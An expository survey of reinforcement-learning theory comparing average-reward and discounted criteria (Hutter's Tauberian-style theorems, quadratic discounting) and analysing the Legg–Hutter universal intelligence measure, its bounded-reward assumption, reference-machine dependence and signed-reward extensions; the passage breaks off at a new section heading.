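The long-run average does not depend on the rewards in any finite initial period, while a discounted sum depends mostly on rewards in the near future. Hutter proves that the two scores nevertheless approach the same number as the agent ages, provided that each has a limit and the discount weights never increase from one cycle to the next.

### Two scores for one sequence of rewards

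Hutter considers a single endless sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, such as one policy would produce in an environment without chance. (His main theorems also extend to environments with chance.) He compares the running average Uₘ of the first m rewards with the discounted value from cycle k onwards,

Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …)/Γₖ,

where Γₖ is the total weight of cycle k and all later cycles. Dividing by Γₖ keeps Vₖ between 0 and 1, which makes its values at different ages comparable. Uₘ covers what the agent has received so far, and Vₖ covers what it has yet to receive.

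We want to know whether Uₘ and Vₖ converge as m and k grow, and whether their limits are equal. This is easy to answer for Legg's exploring agent, which earns 1 in every cycle after the 90th. Uₘ converges to 1, and Vₖ is 1 from cycle 91 on under any discount.

### How the horizon grows

In general, whether the average and the discounted value agree depends on how the agent's horizon changes with age. Hutter's proofs use the quasi-horizon Γₖ/γₖ, the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if every cycle used as much as the current one. They use this instead of the effective horizon, which covers about half of the remaining weight.

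| Discount | Weight of cycle k | Effective horizon at cycle 100 | Effective horizon at cycle 1,000 | Quasi-horizon at cycle 100 | Quasi-horizon at cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.95ᵏ | 14 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 100 | 1,000 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Power | 1/k^1.5 | about 300 | about 3,000 | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 460 | about 6,900 |

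Both horizons grow in proportion to the agent's age under power weights, as they do under quadratic ones. For the weights 1/k^(1+ε), the effective horizon is about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k and the quasi-horizon is about k/ε. The weights 1/k have an infinite sum, so they are not a valid discount. The near-harmonic weights fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Their effective horizon grows like k² and their quasi-horizon like k ln k.

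### Three theorems

Hutter proves the following for all weights that never increase:

- If the quasi-horizon is always at least some fixed fraction of the agent's age and the average converges, then the discounted value converges to the same limit.
- If the quasi-horizon is always at most some fixed multiple of the agent's age and the discounted value converges, then the average converges to the same limit.
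- If both converge, their limits are equal, however the quasi-horizon behaves.

Quadratic and power weights meet both conditions on the quasi-horizon, so the average converges if and only if the discounted value does. Under geometric weights, the average converges whenever the discounted value does, but the converse can fail. Under near-harmonic weights, only the converse holds.

When rewards come in runs of 1s and 0s, for example, the average converges only if the runs become negligible compared with the agent's age. A horizon proportional to age then spans many runs, so the discounted value converges too. Conversely, the discounted value converges only if the runs become negligible compared with the horizon. If the horizon grows no faster than the agent's age, the runs are also negligible compared with its age, so the average converges.

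To prove that the limit carries over from the average to the discounted value, Hutter writes Vₖ as a combination of averages. Picture the weights from cycle k onwards as a row of bars that get shorter to the right, and cut the picture into horizontal slices. The slice between the heights γⱼ₊₁ and γⱼ gives equal weight to cycles k to j, so it contributes a multiple of the plain total rₖ + … + rⱼ. That total equals jUⱼ − (k − 1)Uₖ₋₁. Adding up the slices gives

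Vₖ = (1 + cₖ) × (a weighted mean of Uₖ, Uₖ₊₁, Uₖ₊₂, …) − cₖ × Uₖ₋₁,

where cₖ = (k − 1)γₖ/Γₖ is roughly the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon. If every average from Uₖ₋₁ onwards is within a margin e of some number, Vₖ is within (1 + 2cₖ)e of it.

With quadratic weights, cₖ is always below 1, so the margin at most triples and Vₖ converges whenever the average does. With geometric weights at γ = 0.9, cₖ is (k − 1)/10, which reaches 100 at cycle 1,001 and keeps growing. Small changes in the average can then correspond to large changes in Vₖ.

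The proof in the other direction is similar. Hutter writes the average of rₖ, …, rₘ as a slightly scaled-up mean of Vₖ, …, Vₘ minus a multiple of Vₘ₊₁. This multiple stays bounded if the quasi-horizon grows no faster than the agent's age.

One more step shows that the two limits are equal whenever both exist. If the quasi-horizon is not bounded by a multiple of the agent's age, it exceeds the age in infinitely many cycles. In those cycles cₖ is below 1, so over them Vₖ approaches the limit of the average. Since Vₖ has only one limit, the two limits are equal. This holds even for a discount that alternates between geometric and near-harmonic stretches, where the existence of one limit doesn't guarantee the existence of the other.

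### Sequences for which only one limit exists

The simplest example is 1, 0, 1, 0, … under geometric weights with γ = 0.9. The average converges to 0.5, but Vₖ alternates forever between 1/1.9 (about 0.526), when the next reward is 1, and 0.9/1.9 (about 0.474), when it is 0. Raising γ to 0.99 narrows the range to 0.4975–0.5025, but Vₖ still alternates. With quadratic weights, the quasi-horizon near cycle 100 is about the same as for γ = 0.99, so Vₖ has about the same range there, and the range then keeps shrinking.

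The table also includes two sequences with runs that grow longer. Where it gives a range, the score keeps oscillating, and its swings either reach each end of the range or get ever closer to it.

| Rewards | Average | V, geometric | V, quadratic | V, near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 | 0.474 to 0.526 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
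| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a geometric agent's fixed horizon eventually fits inside a single run. At the start of a run of 51 rewards of 1, Vₖ is above 0.995, and at the start of the 50 zeros before it, Vₖ is below 0.006. At the start of the same 51 rewards, a quadratic agent is 1,276 cycles old, and half of its remaining weight covers about 20 runs, in which the 1s and 0s nearly balance.

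In the third row, the doubling runs prevent the average from converging, but Vₖ still converges because the weights are near-harmonic. A run that starts at cycle 2ⁿ has a total weight roughly proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)). The agent therefore weights successive runs as a quadratic agent weights successive cycles, and consecutive runs have nearly equal weight. From cycle 2²⁰ (about one million) on, Vₖ stays within about 0.013 of 0.5.

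Hutter also proves that neither condition on the quasi-horizon can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount that violates one of them, he constructs rewards for which one limit exists and the other doesn't. An example for geometric weights with γ = 0.9 has a reward of 1 for seven cycles in a row, starting at cycles 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise. The average converges to 0, but Vₖ rises above 0.52 at the start of every group of 1s and falls back to almost 0 after it.

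The requirement that weights never increase is also necessary. Suppose a discount gives zero weight to every odd cycle and positive weight to every even one. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average is 0.5 but Vₖ is always 0, so both limits exist and they differ. Smoothness is no substitute. Hutter's second example uses weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k², whose ratio from one cycle to the next approaches 1. When the runs have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, these weights swell during each run of 0s and shrink during each run of 1s. The average is again 0.5, while Vₖ converges to 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. (Hutter prints 1/2 − 1/π, which would be right with 1 in place of the 2 in the formula.)

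### Why this does not settle which policy is best

The equality is between the average and the discounted value of the same reward sequence late in the agent's life. But an agent that chooses a policy in cycle 1 maximises V₁, which can rank policies very differently from Vₖ for large k.

Suppose an agent must make one permanent choice between a reward of 1 followed by 0 forever and a reward of 0 followed by 0.9 forever. The average and Vₖ both converge to 0 for the first option and to 0.9 for the second, as Hutter's theorem implies. But quadratic weights put half of the total weight on cycle 1, so V₁ is 0.5 for the first option and 0.45 for the second. An agent that maximises V₁ therefore takes the immediate reward and gets the worst possible average. Geometric weights with γ = 0.95 lead to the better choice here, but they also give a higher value to Legg's steady agent than to his exploring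 one.

### When the best achievable values converge together

Another way to make a discounting agent more far-sighted is to keep it in cycle 1 and raise γ towards 1. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, recalls a classical theorem of Hardy and Littlewood that, for a single reward sequence, V₁ converges as γ approaches 1 if and only if the average converges, and to the same limit. For 1, 0, 1, 0, …, V₁ is 1/(1 + γ), which approaches the average, 1/2.

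However, an agent with choices may use a different policy for each γ or each lifetime, so the best achievable discounted and average values can have different limits. For instance, in part of one of Renault's examples, the agent picks a number n once, then receives n rewards of 0, n rewards of 1, and 0 forever after.

- Over a known lifetime of T cycles, it does best with n = T/2, for an average of 1/2.
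- With geometric weights, choosing n is worth γⁿ − γ²ⁿ, which is at most 1/4 and comes close to it when γⁿ is about 1/2.
- If the weights are 1/K on cycles K + 1 to 2K and 0 elsewhere, it does best with n = K, for a value of 1.

As the horizons grow, the best values therefore converge to 1/2, 1/4 and 1, although every single policy has a long-run average of 0.

Renault reports that Lehrer and Sorin proved in 1992 that the best average over T cycles and the best geometrically discounted value cannot disagree in this way if either converges uniformly. Uniform convergence means that, for any margin, the value stays within that margin of its limit from every starting state once T, or γ, passes a single threshold. Convergence in the example is not uniform, because an agent about to receive n rewards of 1 has an average of 1 over the next n cycles but a long-run average of 0, and n can be arbitrarily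 large.

Monderer and Sorin, in *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming*, extend the result from geometric weights to other families of non-increasing weights. As in Hutter's proof, they turn weights on rewards into weights on running averages of different lengths. The weight on the first cycle must tend to 0 within the family. For uniform convergence to carry over from the weighted values to the plain averages, the family must also contain, for every large n, weights that place at least a fixed share on averages with lengths just below n. For it to carry over from the plain averages to the weighted values, the family must contain weights that place nearly all of the total on averages with lengths between a fixed fraction of n and n.

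Even uniform convergence doesn't guarantee that any one policy does well over all long lifetimes. In Monderer and Sorin's counterexample, the agent picks a branch of length n, which gives about √n rewards of 0, then rewards close to 1 until cycle n, then 0 forever. The agent can move to a new branch before the current one runs out, but every branch lowers the ceiling on later rewards, and shorter branches lower it more. With a very long known lifetime T, the agent picks n = T and averages close to 1. If it lives forever, it has to keep changing branches. The ceiling can fall by at most 1 in total, and the reduction shrinks so slowly with n that the branch lengths must grow extremely fast. The run of zeros at the start of a new branch is then longer than the whole history so far, and the running average falls back towards 0.

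The best average over T cycles thus converges to 1 at the start, but Monderer and Sorin prove that no policy, even a randomised one, has a lower average above 0. They cite Lehrer and Monderer's earlier result that a uniform limit always equals the supremum of the upper averages. The limit of the best values is therefore optimistic, and an agent that doesn't know when it will stop may be unable to achieve it.

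Neither problem arises with finitely many states. Monderer and Sorin note that Mertens and Neyman found conditions that hold in every finite setting and guarantee that the limit equals the best lower average. Renault's main theorem also implies that with finitely many states, all sufficiently patient weights lead to the same limiting value, even if the weights sometimes increase. He measures impatience by adding up the absolute changes in weight from one cycle to the next. This sum is 1/T for a plain average over T cycles and 1 − γ for normalised geometric weights. He left open whether, with infinitely many states, uniform convergence of the averages guarantees the same for all patient weights.

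*A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (2010) proves that averages and geometric discounting are also equivalent in continuous time. *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (Khlopin, 2016) proves the same for two-player zero-sum games.

### The case for quadratic discounting

Hutter recommends the weights 1/k², which behave like 1/(k(k + 1)) but have less convenient sums. He does so partly because power weights are the boundary case in his theorems, where each limit exists exactly when the other does. He also values that they need no preset time scale, such as a fixed lifetime m or a geometric factor γ. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had already described power weights as time-scale invariant. If every reward arrives at twice its original cycle number, all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of reward sequences stays the same.

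The agent also keeps its plans, because each quadratic weight belongs to a fixed cycle. In their work on time-consistent discounting, Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that a discount is time consistent in every environment exactly when its weights at each age are proportional to its initial weights.

But the designer must still choose the exponent, which determines how far the agent looks ahead relative to its age. With weights 1/k^1.5 the effective horizon is about three times the agent's age, and with 1/k^1.1 it is about 1,023 times. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions an alternative with no exponent to choose, the weights 2 to the power −K(k), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. With these weights, the horizon grows faster than any computable function. However, the weights sometimes increase, because a large round number can have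 a shorter program than a smaller irregular one, so Hutter's theorems do not cover them.

The agent's behaviour also depends on which cycle counts as the first. Two quadratic agents in identical situations can act differently because one is older, and resetting an agent's clock makes it short-sighted again. This matters most when early mistakes are permanent, as in the choice between 1 now and 0.9 forever. The agent would choose correctly from cycle 2 onwards, but by then the choice is no longer available.

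In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tried to observe a growing horizon in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment and could either take a reward of 4 in each cycle or follow a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. With weights 1/k^1.01, it took the small rewards for about 100 cycles, then began to mix the two, and finally followed the six-step path every time. Over 200 cycles it earned 15,412, compared with 33,000 for always following the six-step path and 792 for always taking the small rewards. As the theory predicts, they detected no changes of plan.

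The agent's planner is a likelier cause of the early short-sightedness than the discount, because it estimates values by sampling possible futures instead of calculating them exactly. Even with the discount, the agent should have chosen the long path from the start. In cycle 1, the reward of 1,000 five cycles later has a discounted value of about 164, while taking 4 in each of the first seven cycles, which is as far as the planner looked, is worth only about 10.

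A more serious objection concerns learning. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy weakly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between the best achievable discounted value and the policy's own, averaged over all steps so far, tends to 0. They construct such a policy for the class of all computable deterministic environments under geometric weights, but it is not computable. They also prove that no such policy, computable or not, exists for the same class under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)).

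The reason is that quadratic discounting still gives weight to opportunities that take as long to test as the agent has already lived. In the proof, one action earns 1/2 and the other slightly less, but in some environments choosing the worse action from cycle t to cycle 2t unlocks a reward of 1 forever. Each such test takes up about half of the agent's life so far, so if it keeps testing, the gap between its average reward and 1/2 does not shrink to zero in environments with nothing to unlock. If it eventually stops, it misses the reward in an environment where only a later test would have worked. A geometric agent needs tests only somewhat longer than its fixed horizon, so they can become a negligible share of its life. Kim and Lee likewise extend the guarantees for their universal agent only to weights that fall faster than some geometric sequence, which excludes quadratic ones.

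Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) give a weaker guarantee in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Their agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value tends to 0 under any discount with a finite sum, including the quadratic. This is compatible with the negative result because long tests that sacrifice reward can recur forever, as long as the probability of being in one at any given time tends to 0.

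## Environments whose total reward is bounded: the Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter use the plain sum of rewards and consider only environments in which that sum is bounded. They wanted a single definition of machine intelligence, and a discount with an adjustable γ would have given a different definition for each value of γ. In *Universal Intelligence* they consider quadratic weights but choose to restrict the environments, which they find simpler and more general.

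### Replacing the discount with a bound

Legg and Hutter point out that discounting both keeps the sum of rewards finite and sets a time preference. They instead require that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1, whatever the agent does, and call such an environment reward-summable. The choice of 1 as the bound only sets the unit of reward. The value of a policy is then its expected undiscounted total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

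The total reward must be at most 1 in every possible history, not just in expectation. Suppose an environment tosses a coin once, then gives a reward of 1 in each of the first two cycles if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The expected total is 1, but the environment is not reward-summable because the total is 2 when the coin lands heads. An endless game of guessing coin tosses, with a reward of 1 per correct guess, isn't reward-summable either. To qualify, its rewards would have to get smaller and smaller or eventually stop.

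### The formula

The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

E is the set of all computable reward-summable environments. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each of its responses, so its behaviour may involve chance. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is the one AIXI uses. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of its shortest program on a fixed universal computer called the reference machine.

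On the reference machine, no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and Υ also lies between 0 and 1. Legg notes that Υ(π) equals the value of π in the mixture of all these environments. One can therefore read it as the expected total reward of an agent that knows only that its environment is computable, reward-summable and more likely to be simple than complex.

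Simple environments get far more weight than complex ones. An environment with a 10-bit description has 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times the weight of one with a 100-bit description. Legg's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which can only play chess. It scores lower than an agent that can learn to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111…, because those sequences have much shorter programs than chess. Legg concedes that this is counterintuitive, but replies that only artificial specialists have such an odd mix of abilities, since any human who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of zeros.

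In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Alexander treats this emphasis as a defect. He argues that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The figure of 100 depends on the reference machine. If every program had to begin with the same 101-bit password, no environment would have a complexity of 100 bits or less. But the weights have a finite sum on every machine, so there is always some complexity beyond which all the remaining environments together hardly affect the score.

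### The slide

Legg and Hutter illustrate the bound with a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for a reward of 0. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k). No reward in cycle k exceeds 2^(−k), so the total cannot exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that maximizes only its next reward always rests, and its total is 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16. The highest possible total is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, which an agent gets by climbing and sliding in alternate cycles.

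Legg and Hutter use the slide in arguing that Υ ranks simple agents sensibly. Their first agent acts at random. The second keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, the third extends the table to cover the last two cycles, and the fourth also plans two rewards ahead. Only the fourth climbs the slide deliberately. Legg and Hutter argue that each agent scores higher than the one before because it can exploit more kinds of regularity.

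The argument is informal, and in the slide example a learner may gain little. Suppose an agent rests for ten cycles while it works out the rules, then climbs and slides forever. Its total reward is about 0.0628, compared with 0.0625 for an agent that always rests. The gain is small because rewards have shrunk to 1/1,024 of their original size by cycle 11.

If the rewards did not shrink, resting would always give a reward of 1/16 and sliding a reward of 1. The same learner would then average 1/2 per cycle in the long run, and its slow start would not affect that average. Legg and Hutter's slide multiplies each of these rewards by 2^(−k), which builds in a geometric discount of γ = 1/2, with an effective horizon of one cycle.

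### Where the time preference went

Bounding the total reward makes time preference a property of the environments instead of the formula. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which uses the same kind of measure, describes this as delegating any discounting to the environments.

Whether Legg's steady agent (reward 0.5 in every cycle) or his exploring agent (0.1 for 90 cycles, then 1) scores higher depends on how the total reward is bounded. With the original rewards both totals are infinite, so the task is not reward-summable. One way to make it summable is to multiply each cycle's reward by a weight, with weights that add up to 1. The steady agent then always scores 0.5, and the exploring agent scores higher if more than 4/9 of the weight falls after cycle 90. Another way is to give the original rewards until their total reaches 1, and nothing afterwards, in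 which case both agents score 1.

| Payment in cycle k | Share of weight after cycle 90 | Steady agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward × 2^(−k) | about 10⁻²⁷ | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Reward × 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1.1% | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Reward × 0.001 × 0.999^(k−1) | 91% | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Full reward until the total reaches 1 | no weights | 1 | 1 |

The steady agent wins the first two versions by a wide margin, and the exploring agent wins the third. Under the cap they tie, because both reach a total of 1, the steady agent after two cycles and the exploring agent after ten. An agent that does nothing for a million cycles and then starts work also gets 1. The capped total, like the plain total, therefore doesn't penalize delay and can produce ties.

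All four versions belong to E, so they all contribute to Υ. Legg observes that the class in effect represents every possible time preference, because it contains every reward-summable environment, though strictly it represents only the computable ones. To describe a discounted version of a task, a program must contain a description of the task, a description of the discount and a few bits to combine them. Versions with simple discounts therefore get more weight than versions with complicated ones. The measure still has a time preference, which is an average of many, weighted by simplicity.

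The weights can decide which agent scores higher. If the four versions have equal weight, the steady agent averages 0.63 and the exploring agent 0.53. If the 2^(−k) version has a program three bits shorter than the others, it gets eight times the weight of each of the others, and the steady agent leads by 0.55 to 0.26. If the 0.999 version has the shorter program instead, the exploring agent leads by 0.78 to 0.55.

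By a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, averaging over all computable weightings of a task gives cycle k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), up to a constant factor, where K(k) is the complexity of the number k. Hutter had earlier mentioned these weights as a discount that doesn't require choosing an exponent, and they are implicit in Legg and Hutter's measure.

The one real difference from an ordinary discount is that the agent can discover the time preference and adapt to it. If it takes the steady option in the first cycle, it receives 0.25 in the first two versions, 0.0005 in the third and 0.5 under the cap. An agent that knows the four versions can therefore tell after one cycle whether a long exploration is worthwhile. If it explores only in the third version, it averages 0.73 over the four with equal weights, more than either of Legg's agents. By contrast, an agent that maximises a discounted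 sum with γ = 0.95 has the same time preference whatever it observes.

The way an environment keeps its total reward within the bound can reverse the ranking of two agents, so the bound is more than the "technical constraint" that Legg and Veness (2011) call it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Does the bound secure a best policy?

An environment with bounded total reward may still have no optimal policy. The claim-once environment, for example, is reward-summable, but a later claim always yields a larger reward.

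One could object that the claim can give infinitely many different rewards, while Legg and Hutter's formal definition takes observations and rewards from a finite set. (The slide can too, yet they use it as an example.) The objection has some force, because a finite set of rewards has a smallest positive one, δ, and a history whose total is at most 1 can then include at most 1/δ positive rewards. Only finitely many totals are therefore possible, so an environment without chance has a highest achievable total.

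However, the problem returns when rewards are random, even if each reward is either 0 or 1. Suppose the first claim, made in cycle t, pays 1 with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise pays nothing. No history has a total above 1, but each policy has the same expected total as in the original environment, so there is still no best policy.

Lattimore and Hutter's corrected theorem guarantees a best policy under a stricter condition, that the highest expected reward still available must shrink to zero. The slide meets this condition because at most 2^(−k) remains after cycle k. The capped version of Legg's task does not, because an agent can idle for any length of time and still collect the full reward of 1. Imposing the condition would exclude every environment where a reward of fixed size stays available forever. The time preference would then no longer be optional, because every remaining environment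 would penalise sufficiently long delays.

### Does Υ have a maximum?

Legg and Hutter define the upper limit of intelligence as the maximum of Υ over all policies, and equate it with the score of AIXI. AIXI normally uses a discount, so Legg specifies an undiscounted version that considers only reward-summable environments. He describes this agent as the most intelligent by construction. Legg and Veness also name AIXI as the top scorer. None of these works proves that this maximum exists.

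Since Υ cannot exceed 1, its supremum exists. If some policy attains it, the modified AIXI does too, because it is defined to maximise value in the mixture. This leaves open whether any policy attains it. A general theorem shows that one does for the version of the measure in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which has an explicit discount and finitely many actions and percepts. Leike and Hutter note that the original measure has no explicit discount, so the theorem does not cover it.

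The rest of this argument is inference rather than a published result. The mixture used to define Υ gives the claim-once environment positive weight. The total reward is therefore not continuous, and the usual proof that an optimal policy exists fails. An optimal policy may still exist, because a mixture can have one even if one of its environments does not.

A simple example is a mixture of two environments that look identical until the agent's first claim. The claim-once environment has weight w, and a claim in cycle t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The other has weight 1 − w and gives 1/t, so there the agent should claim as early as possible. The expected reward for a claim in cycle t is w(1 − 1/t) + (1 − w)/t = w + (1 − 2w)/t.

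| Program for the environment that rewards haste | w | Value of claiming in cycle t | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit shorter than the other program | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/(3t) | claim in cycle 1 |
| Equally long | 1/2 | 1/2 | claim in any cycle |
| One bit longer | 2/3 | 2/3 − 1/(3t) | none |

Here, a one-bit difference determines whether a best policy exists. The full mixture contains some environments that reward acting early and others that reward waiting, with rewards that change at every computable rate, however slow, so examining any one environment cannot show whether the mixture has a best policy. No one has proved whether Υ has a maximum for every reference machine, for only some, or for none.

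With finitely many actions and percepts, some policy always attains the lowest possible score. Some sequence of policies has scores that approach the infimum, and a subsequence of it converges to a policy π. Over the first m cycles, the expected total of π is the limit of the expected totals of the policies in the subsequence, so it cannot exceed the infimum. This holds for every m, so the whole expected total of π cannot exceed the infimum either. The same argument does not work for the maximum, because the policies may claim their reward later and later, in which case the limit policy never claims it and can score less than the supremum.

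If Υ had no maximum, it would still work well as a scale, since comparing two agents requires only their scores, but this would affect the claim that AIXI is at the top. Legg describes the perfect agent as one that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Where no best policy exists, an agent that chooses this way may earn nothing, as in the claim-once environment.

A computable agent can achieve nearly the top score. Any policy collects all but a small part of its expected total reward within some finite number of cycles, so a lookup table that copies the policy's actions for those cycles scores almost as much, or more. For the discounted measure, Leike and Hutter prove the stronger result that computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score that any policy achieves.

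### Is a bounded total realistic?

Legg and Hutter themselves raise the objection that real environments do not satisfy such a bound. An artificial game such as chess can easily have a limited total reward, but if the environment is the whole universe, it seems unreasonable to expect it to stop rewarding an agent once the total reaches 1.

Legg and Hutter reply that the universe doesn't contain rewards. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans this happens internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. But if reward were part of the agent and fully under its control, the agent could give itself the maximum in every cycle, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The bound would then restrict only the goal system.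 They include the goal system in the environment to keep the model simple, and suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as an easy way to enforce the bound.

This answers the complaint that the bound misdescribes the physical world, but whoever builds a goal system still has to make the choice that the bound was meant to avoid, which is how to spread a total reward of 1 over a lifetime of unknown length. Legg and Hutter themselves suggest using a discount. The formula for Υ doesn't require this choice because it averages over all possible goal systems, but the designer of a factory robot has to make it because the robot has only one.

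Anyone building a practical test of intelligence would face the same choice. Legg proposes to estimate Υ by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe and weighting the results by program length. But no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its rewards could add up to more than 1. The tester would therefore have to enforce the bound, perhaps with a discount or a cap, and Legg's example of two agents shows that this decision can change which agent scores higher.

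Rewards can also become too small for a real machine to register. In cycle 1,000 the slide gives a reward of at most 2^(−1000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If a machine can't register a reward below 0.001, a total of 1 allows at most 1,000 rewards that it can register, after which the agent has nothing left to gain. A goal system could avoid such tiny rewards by giving at most one reward of 1 and deciding at random in each cycle whether to give it, with the probability set so that the expected rewards stay the same. The agent would then learn much less from each reward, because almost every reward it saw would be 0.

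### Rewards and punishments

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to rewards between −1 and 1. Because total reward may then be undefined, the paper considers only "well-behaved" environments, which are computable and give every agent an expected total reward that exists and lies between −1 and 1.

This condition restricts only the final expected total. An environment that gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 100 cycles, −1 in each of the next 100 and 0 after that is well-behaved, since every agent ends with a total of 0, even though the total after cycle 100 is 100. A bound on the final total is guaranteed to limit the total at every earlier time only if rewards are never negative.

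The extension's main result concerns agents, environments and their duals. The dual of an environment is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent acts as the original agent would if every past reward had the opposite sign. If an agent has value V in some environment, its dual has value −V in the dual environment.

Alexander and Hutter then choose a reference machine on which every environment has the same complexity as its dual. They show how to construct one from any machine whose inputs use a suitable code, by adding a bit to the start of each program that specifies whether to reverse the rewards. On such a machine, an agent's dual has the opposite score.

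An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0. For example, if an agent that repeats one action forever earns 0.3 in some environment, it loses 0.3 in the dual environment, which has the same weight. The original measure has no such zero point, because some environments reward every agent, including one that acts at random.

Agents that reliably receive punishment have negative scores. Alexander and Hutter also propose measuring the absolute value of the score, since getting every answer wrong in a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every answer right. They regard the two measures as equally valid. The signed score measures performance, while the absolute value measures the ability to consistently raise or lower rewards.

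Subtracting a constant from the original rewards does not give the same result. If an environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k, subtracting 1 from each reward changes the total from 1 to minus infinity. Reversing the sign of each reward changes the total to −1, so it stays bounded.

### Ties that the real numbers cannot break

In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen use negative rewards to construct a troubling tie. In their "Garden of Eden" environment, the agent receives 1 at the start, −1 the first time it takes a forbidden action, and 0 at all other times. Its total is therefore 1 if it never takes the forbidden action and 0 if it ever does, no matter when.

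Suppose one agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% on each turn and another with probability 99%. Both are certain to take it eventually, so both have an expected total of 0. But after 100 turns, the first agent still has its reward with probability 0.37, and the second with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Alexander and Pedersen choose a reference machine on which every environment except the Garden has the same complexity as its dual. The Garden's complexity is 1 bit and its dual's is 2 bits. For agents that ignore rewards, all other environments cancel out, and the score is (1/2 − 1/4) × V = V/4, where V is the value in the Garden. Both agents have V = 0, so both score 0, although the first is clearly better for anyone who will run it for a limited time. The machine is contrived, but they conjecture that more familiar machines have similar ties, which would be hard to exhibit because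 the sum that defines Υ is hard to calculate.

They break the tie with hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely small and infinitely large ones. They use the whole sequence of expected running totals as the score instead of taking its limit. To compare two sequences, they fix in advance which sets of cycle numbers count as a "majority", and the sequence that is ahead on a majority of cycles ranks higher. The rules for majorities ensure that a sequence that stays ahead from some cycle on always ranks higher. The 1% agent is ahead after every turn, so it gets the higher score. The new score differs from the ordinary one by less than any positive real number, so it only breaks ties.

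This method also requires the expected running total to stay between −1 and 1 after every cycle, not just in the limit. This stricter bound excludes the environment that pays out 100 and later takes it back, and so restores some of the protection that negative rewards had removed.

The comparison resembles overtaking, but it ranks every pair of sequences, and for some pairs the result is arbitrary. Suppose one agent's lead over another in successive cycles is −1/2, +1/4, −1/8, +1/16 and so on. The winner depends on whether the odd or the even cycles count as a majority, and the task doesn't determine which do. A suitable collection of majorities provably exists, but no one can construct one explicitly.

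A discount would break the tie in the Garden more simply. With weights of 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on, the 1% agent has a value of 0.84 and the 99% agent has a value of 0.05. Alexander and Pedersen accept that one could take their paradox as evidence for discounting, but they think Legg and Hutter had good reasons not to discount.

### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that is enough to overturn the ranking of agents. Leike and Hutter prove this for the discounted version of the measure. For any AIXI built with one machine, they construct another machine that gives nearly all the weight to a single environment, where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, although other policies score almost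 1. They also show that every computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the dependence could be useful, since one could measure chess ability by choosing a machine on which chess has a short program. Similarly, a designer who wants patient agents to score well can choose a machine on which γ = 0.999 has a shorter description than γ = 1/2, so the choice of reference machine takes the place of a discount parameter.

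## What each criterion makes of exploration

An agent in an unknown environment has to decide when to give up reward to learn. It can use what it learns only in later cycles, so the value of an experiment depends on how much weight the criterion gives to rewards in those cycles.

### The price of one trial

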